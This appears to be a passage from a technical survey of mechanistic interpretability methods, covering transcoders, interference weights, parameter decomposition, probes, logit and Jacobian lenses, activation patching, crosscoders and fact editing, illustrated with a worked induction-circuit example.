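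*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to reduce the problem. Their latents can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The replacement score is the share of input-to-output paths, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. On an 18-layer model, it was 0.37 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, so even with cross-layer transcoders, 39% of the weight ran through at least one error node. The score also doesn't measure whether the attention patterns have been explained, so a graph can score well and still omit the matching step of induction.

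The average path was also shorter, at 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but the model's own computation may take more steps than the graph shows. If one latent activates a second, which activates a third, a cross-layer latent can write the final result directly and leave out the middle step.

A graph explains only the quantity it starts from, usually the logit of one token. Palit and colleagues compared token-logit graphs with graphs for a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B. Removing latents that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the predicted token. Removing those that appeared only in the token's graph changed every prediction but hardly affected the score.

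### Interference in the weights

Attribution graphs cover one input at a time. Multiplying the weights out would describe every input at once, as the QK and OV tables do for tokens, but unrelated latents can have large weights between them just because their directions overlap. Researchers call these interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah and colleagues found that a weight's effect on the loss predicts whether it belongs to the circuit that a toy network was trained to implement.

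In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and logits, which gave about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight worsens any prediction it affects.

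The researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's output by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where a holds the weight's contributions to the logits and p the model's output probabilities. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, the result is 0.125 nats. If it adds 3 to a token with probability 0.0001, the result is only about 0.00045. A large weight can therefore be nearly irrelevant, because other paths make its target improbable.

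Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, which is not a small circuit. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights lowered the loss on average, though for many of them the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For induction, this means that a large entry in a QK or OV table does not by itself show that a head uses that match or copy on real text.

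### Components that span heads

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple components:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Component c reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. A layer's query matrix contains the weights of all its heads, so one component can belong to several heads. Training favours components that matter on few inputs, and requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the components that don't matter on a given input is removed. About 10,000 components ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

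Attention scores again become sums over pairs, this time of query and key components. In several layer 1 heads, the same pair interacts most strongly at short distances. Removing its contribution from the scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. Previous-token behaviour in this model is therefore spread over several heads, although one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the stream, which would let the layer carry more forward than one head could. This is not the attention superposition that Luger and colleagues are looking for, because the strongest head is recognisable as a previous-token head by itself.

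The decomposition is only partly faithful to the model. When the components that the method marked as unneeded were removed by random amounts, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. A harsher test searches for the most damaging way to remove these components. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the results show that some combinations of these components cannot be removed without changing the output.

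Another obstacle is the amount of compute that decomposition takes. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only the weights that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. Repeated sequences would be a natural choice of input, since Braun and colleagues examined three attention behaviours in detail, including the previous-token step of induction but not the copying step.

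## Deciding which layer holds a piece of information

Someone who says that layer 14 of a model holds a fact may mean that layer 14 is the first to write it, that a probe can read it there, that changing it there changes the output, or that a component in layer 14 uses it. These four meanings can give answers many layers apart in a trained model, and they give different answers even in the two-layer induction circuit.

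### The induction circuit, site by site

Consider A B C D A again, with the previous-token head in layer 1 and the induction head in layer 2. The table follows five pieces of information through the model:

| Information | What writes it | Where a probe can read it | Where changing it alters the final prediction | What uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 holds A | Embedding | Position 1, at every depth | Position 1, before layer 1 | Layer 1 head, as a value |
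| Position 2 follows an A | Layer 1 head | Position 2, from layer 1 to the end | Position 2, between the layers | Layer 2 head, as a key |
| Position 2 holds B | Embedding | Position 2, at every depth | Position 2, any time before layer 2 | Layer 2 head, as a value |
| Position 5 holds A | Embedding | Position 5, at every depth | Position 5, any time before layer 2 | Layer 2 head, as a query |
| B comes next | Layer 2 head | Position 5, after layer 2 | Position 5, after layer 2 | Unembedding |

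The second row is the mark that the previous-token head leaves at position 2. Layer 1 writes it and layer 2 uses it, but nothing removes it, so it stays in the residual stream until the end. A probe would still read it perfectly after layer 2, even though changing it there no longer affects the prediction. B is readable at position 2 from the embedding onward, but it becomes a prediction at position 5 only in layer 2.

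### Probes at every layer

To locate a property with probes, a researcher picks a token position, collects labelled inputs and saves the residual stream at that position after each layer. The researcher then trains the same kind of classifier on each layer and tests it on new inputs with different wording. Repeating this on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the accuracy comes from the input alone. According to Barez and colleagues, many studies like this appeared between 2016 and 2019, and they found a wide range of properties in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

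If accuracy first rises at layer 10, this kind of probe can read the property from layer 10 onwards. The property may have been present earlier in a form that the probe can't read. Accuracy often stays high in later layers because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so the layer with the highest accuracy is not necessarily the layer that computes the property.

Palit and colleagues instead recorded the average probe score on positive examples after each layer and picked the layer with the largest single increase. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity but layer 1 for truthfulness.

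This rule gives a layer for any curve, even a nearly flat one. A probe score is a dot product, so it can also jump because the residual stream vector gets longer. The Llama result for truthfulness is also doubtful because the average score at layer 1 was only 0.11, and removing the latents that appeared only in the probe's attribution graph did not change that score.

The same experiments show that the information a probe can read is only loosely connected to the information the model uses. In the earlier toxicity example, removing the probe's own latents lowered the score without changing the predicted token. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, removing the probe's own latents lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the predicted token on 25% of prompts. Removing the latents shared by the probe's graph and the token's graph lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the token on 67%. So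 some of what the probe reads at layer 14 also contributes to the output, but we can't tell how much from the probe's accuracy.

### The logit lens

The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream after an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_\ell)$$

Researchers then plot the rank of a chosen token against the layer. A high rank shows that the residual stream already points towards that token in the coordinates the unembedding reads. The method can miss information stored in other coordinates.

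In the induction circuit, the lens would correctly show B appearing at position 5 after layer 2. But at position 2, the stream after layer 1 is $e_B + Pe_A$, where the previous-token head has put $Pe_A$ in a part of the stream separate from the token embeddings. The unembedding may not turn that part into a higher score for A, so the lens can fail to show $Pe_A$, even though it made the prediction possible. A probe trained on $Pe_A$ would detect it.

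The tuned lens, a later method, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output probabilities. This makes earlier layers easier to read but introduces another error. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step. For example, if "spider" in the residual stream predicts the answer "8" well, the map can output "8" before any layer has computed the number of legs.

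### Activation patching

Probes and lenses leave the model unchanged, so they can't show where information matters. Activation patching can. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write a clean prompt and a corrupted one that have the same length and differ only in the information to be traced.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace the activation at one site with the clean one.
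4. Measure how much of the clean answer returns.
5. Repeat for every layer and position.

If D is the logit of the right answer minus that of an alternative, the share recovered is

$$\frac{D_{patched} - D_{corrupted}}{D_{clean} - D_{corrupted}}$$

The result depends on what the corruption changes. Suppose the clean text is A B C D A and the corrupted text is A E C D A. The model now predicts E, and the logit of B minus that of E falls from 3.90 to −3.90. Alternatively, corrupt the first token to give X B C D A. The last A then has no earlier match, the induction head attends equally to all five positions, and the logit of B minus that of C falls from 3.87 to 0. Patching the whole stream at one site gives these recovered shares:

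| Patched site | B changed to E | First A changed to X |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, before layer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 2, before layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 1, between the layers | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2, between the layers | 1 | 1 |
| Position 2, after layer 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 5, after layer 2 | 1 | 1 |

Changing B traces the token that the circuit copies, while changing the first A traces the mark it uses to find that token. A researcher who changed only the first A might conclude that position 2 holds nothing the circuit uses before layer 1, although the copied token is there from the start.

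Patching the whole stream restores everything earlier layers wrote at that position. At the final position after the last layer, the recovered share is 1 in any model, because only the unembedding remains. A high share therefore shows that the information passes through a site, not that the layer produced it. Finding the component that wrote it requires patching the output of one head or MLP at a time.

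What patching tests also depends on its direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that site is enough to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the site is necessary, though it may have little effect if another head can do the same job.

### Ablation by layer

A simpler test is to ablate everything one layer adds, or a chosen direction in one layer. In the induction circuit, removing the heads of either layer stops the copying, so this test shows that both layers are needed but not which one writes the mark and which one uses it.

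A null result is harder to interpret, even setting aside compensation by other heads. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times in succession. Each loop tends to reconstruct the original content after an ablation, so the researchers had to repeat the ablation in every remaining loop. In another experiment, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. The looped models in that study also make location harder to define, since layer 20 of Ouro runs at four different depths.

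### The layers of heads and the information they move

Yin and Steinhardt located the top 2% of heads by each score in their 12 models, which have 6 to 48 layers. Induction heads were generally in early-middle layers, and function vector heads were slightly deeper. They suggest that the deeper heads may perform more abstract computations, but call this speculative. A head may also be deep because the information it reads is written late.

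A head's layer is where it moves information, which may already have been in the model at an earlier layer. In the worked example, the identity of B is at position 2 before layer 1 and stays there afterwards, and the induction head copies it to position 5 in layer 2. In a model with ten more layers, the induction head could be in any layer after the previous-token head and still copy the same token from the same position. Removing the induction head would make B unreadable at position 5, but B would still be readable at position 2.

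The same caution applies to function vector heads. These heads are scored using a form of activation patching, and a high score shows that the head's output carries information about the task. But an earlier component may have identified the task, with the head only moving the result.

### Why the residual stream blurs location

Suppose a head in layer 5 of a 32-layer model writes a feature to the residual stream, and nothing later removes it. If a separate SAE is trained on the stream after each layer, all 28 SAEs from layer 5 to layer 32 need a latent for this feature. Adding up latents across layers would then count the feature 28 times, and someone who found it in layer 20's SAE might wrongly conclude that layer 20 computes it.

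Dictionaries trained on what each layer adds to the stream, instead of on the stream itself, avoid this error. The feature would then appear only in layer 5's dictionary, unless later layers write it again. One can also compare the latents' directions in neighbouring layers, because a vector that stays in the stream keeps its direction.

A feature can also seem to fade without anything erasing it. Suppose its vector has length 1 while the stream's length grows from 10 after layer 5 to 40 after layer 25. The feature's share of the stream's squared length falls from 1% to about 0.06%. Training a dictionary to minimise squared error then gives much less incentive to include the feature at layer 25, even though its vector is unchanged. To distinguish this from real erasure, such as the erasure of L0H2's output in GELU-4L, a researcher has to follow the original vector through the layers, for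 example with the projection ratio.

### Crosscoders and features spread over layers

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one set of latents:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{enc}\,h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{dec}\,z + b^{\ell}$$

Each latent has one value per token but a separate direction in each layer. The length of that direction shows how strongly the latent appears in the layer. A feature that persists through 28 layers can therefore take up one latent instead of 28.

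Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They found that many latents had substantial weight across most layers, and that the directions of some latents drifted from layer to layer. Persistence alone would explain the weight across layers but not the drift. A vector left in the residual stream keeps the same direction, so if the drift is real, later layers must be adding something.

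A latent that gains weight over many layers has two main explanations. Several layers may each contribute part of the feature, with no single layer containing all of it, which would be superposition across layers. Or one early layer may form the feature and later layers may amplify it.

Removing one layer's contribution could show whether several layers build a feature jointly or later layers only amplify it. Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 each add 1 unit along the feature's direction, for a total of 3. If the layers build the feature jointly, removing layer 3's contribution leaves 2 units. If layers 4 and 5 only amplify layer 3's contribution, removing it leaves none. The crosscoder's weights would look the same in both cases because its encoder takes input from all the layers at once, including those after the layer where the feature forms.

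A wide spread may also come partly from the crosscoder itself. Because it has a limited number of latents, it can use one latent for both an early feature and a different, later feature that usually follows from it. For example, a latent might represent "the current word is Paris" in early layers and "the topic is France" in later ones. The latent's direction would then change across layers even if each feature's direction stayed the same.

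### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) seemed to support the idea that the layer where patching finds a fact is the best place to change it. Its method, causal tracing, adds noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, such as "the Space Needle", then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token. Editing the weights of a single MLP in that region changed individual facts.

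*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where tracing located individual facts with how well edits at different layers changed those facts. The tracing result for a fact gave almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. The choice of layer strongly affected how well an edit worked, but knowing which layers usually worked was a far better guide than tracing.

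The induction circuit suggests why. To make the model predict E instead of B, an editor could change what the induction head writes at position 5, without touching position 2, where patching locates the copied token. An edit can succeed by changing the information somewhere else on its path to the answer. The result of Hase and colleagues therefore shows that a successful edit can't confirm the location, but it doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where information passes.

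In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened this objection by finding that optimised edits at randomly chosen locations could change behaviour very effectively. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that its location encodes the behaviour, especially if the researcher has optimised the edit.

Where an edit is made can still affect how robust it is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to train when removing or changing facts. Training the components that look up facts, rather than those that most affect the output, produced changes that held up better when the question took a different form and were harder to reverse by retraining. Testing only the original prompt would not have revealed this difference, because edits in many layers can easily succeed on it.

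### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaces this assumption with a measurement. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the stream affects the final stream at the same position and at later ones, then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

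Here t′ is t or any later position. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, and moving the residual stream along it makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. The J-space component of an activation is the part that a few of these directions can reconstruct.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through, it showed concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, it showed the next token.

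An empty reading in the early layers could mean that the content is absent or that the lens can't read it. The researchers therefore ran a test without the lens, replacing a word's embedding with a mixture of two country names. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 onwards, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. Something seems to change in the model at that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers lack verbal content.

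The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at a depth of around 71, 42 reached it at around 79, and the final answer, 49, reached it only in the last layers. Consistent with the lens, activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the computation.

### A small component with a large effect

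Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also asked how much of a concept's causal effect comes from its J-space component. They recorded the stream after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, made up of 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

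Next, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen item for another along either the J-space component or the remainder. A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as a country that the prompt only implies. The last column gives the effect of the remainder when the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values:

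| Experiment | What counts as success | J-space share of variance | J-space component swapped | Remainder swapped | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | The new item is among the top five outputs | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Unspoken step | The answer that fits the new step is the top output | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The 59% counts every trial in which the new answer reached the model's top five outputs, even if the model's answer didn't change. The second experiment has a stricter criterion and a smaller gap. The remainder still worked in 28% of trials, but holding the J-space fixed removed most of its effect, so it worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

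These results show that share of variance is a poor guide to which part of an activation matters. A high-variance direction can also matter little, as in the earlier SAE example, where removing one after the first token barely changed the output. A researcher who tried to locate a concept by finding where its vector varies most would probably choose the wrong component, and perhaps the wrong layer.

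In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled both changes to the same magnitude, so the results do not show how much each component contributes at its natural size. The J-space component has 6.5% of the variance and therefore about 25% of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%, so rescaling enlarged the J-space change about 3.8 times as much as the other. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the researchers derived the J-space directions from their effect on the model's words. This objection applies less to the second experiment, because the swapped concept is not itself the answer.

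*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers a possible reason why a small component can matter. It shows, in a simplified model, that the averaged Jacobian favours directions that grow over the remaining layers or persist across tokens, and that do so similarly across contexts. If a direction grows by 10% per layer, a change along it is about 17 times as large after 30 layers, so its variance at an early layer is a poor guide to its eventual size. But averaging also cancels directions that matter in only some contexts, so the lens can miss information that the model uses.

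### When the same information is used for one task only

Where information matters can also depend on the task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the lens showed the language's name at similar rates whatever the model had to do next. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

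Character counts gave a different result. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no counts. Counts did appear when the researchers asked the model how long a line was, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines, so it must also represent line length in some other way that the lens does not show.

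Layer depth also matters. In one task, the model needed a concept's early-layer direction to avoid mentioning the concept, but to name it, the model needed the late-layer direction and not the early one.

### Checks on other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated parts of this work. Wang and Reid used the original fitting procedure on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, as a baseline for their looped models. They gave Qwen the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Over a distance of 39 layers, the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, but "Italy" was still readable. A lens can therefore reveal a particular concept even when it approximates the later layers poorly.

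A lens can miss information that a layer holds. In the looped model Ouro, a lens aimed at the end of the last loop showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops, but lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. The lens aimed at the last loop failed because its linear map could not carry the content from one loop to the next.

According to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. But the percentages in the swap table come from Anthropic's own experiments.

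*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a less favourable result for the Jacobian lens. On 60 test prompts, the logit lens recovered the model's next token better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The author, who is not an AI researcher, initially fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 sequences instead of about 1,000, though using 150 made little difference. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The experiment is evidence against using the Jacobian lens to predict tokens in these small models, but it did not test unspoken intermediate steps or the variance split, so it does not undermine the swap results in Claude.

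One variant in that study produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas, yet it seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Frequent tokens rank well on almost any text, so a rising rank curve is informative only if the lens also gives different tokens for different prompts.
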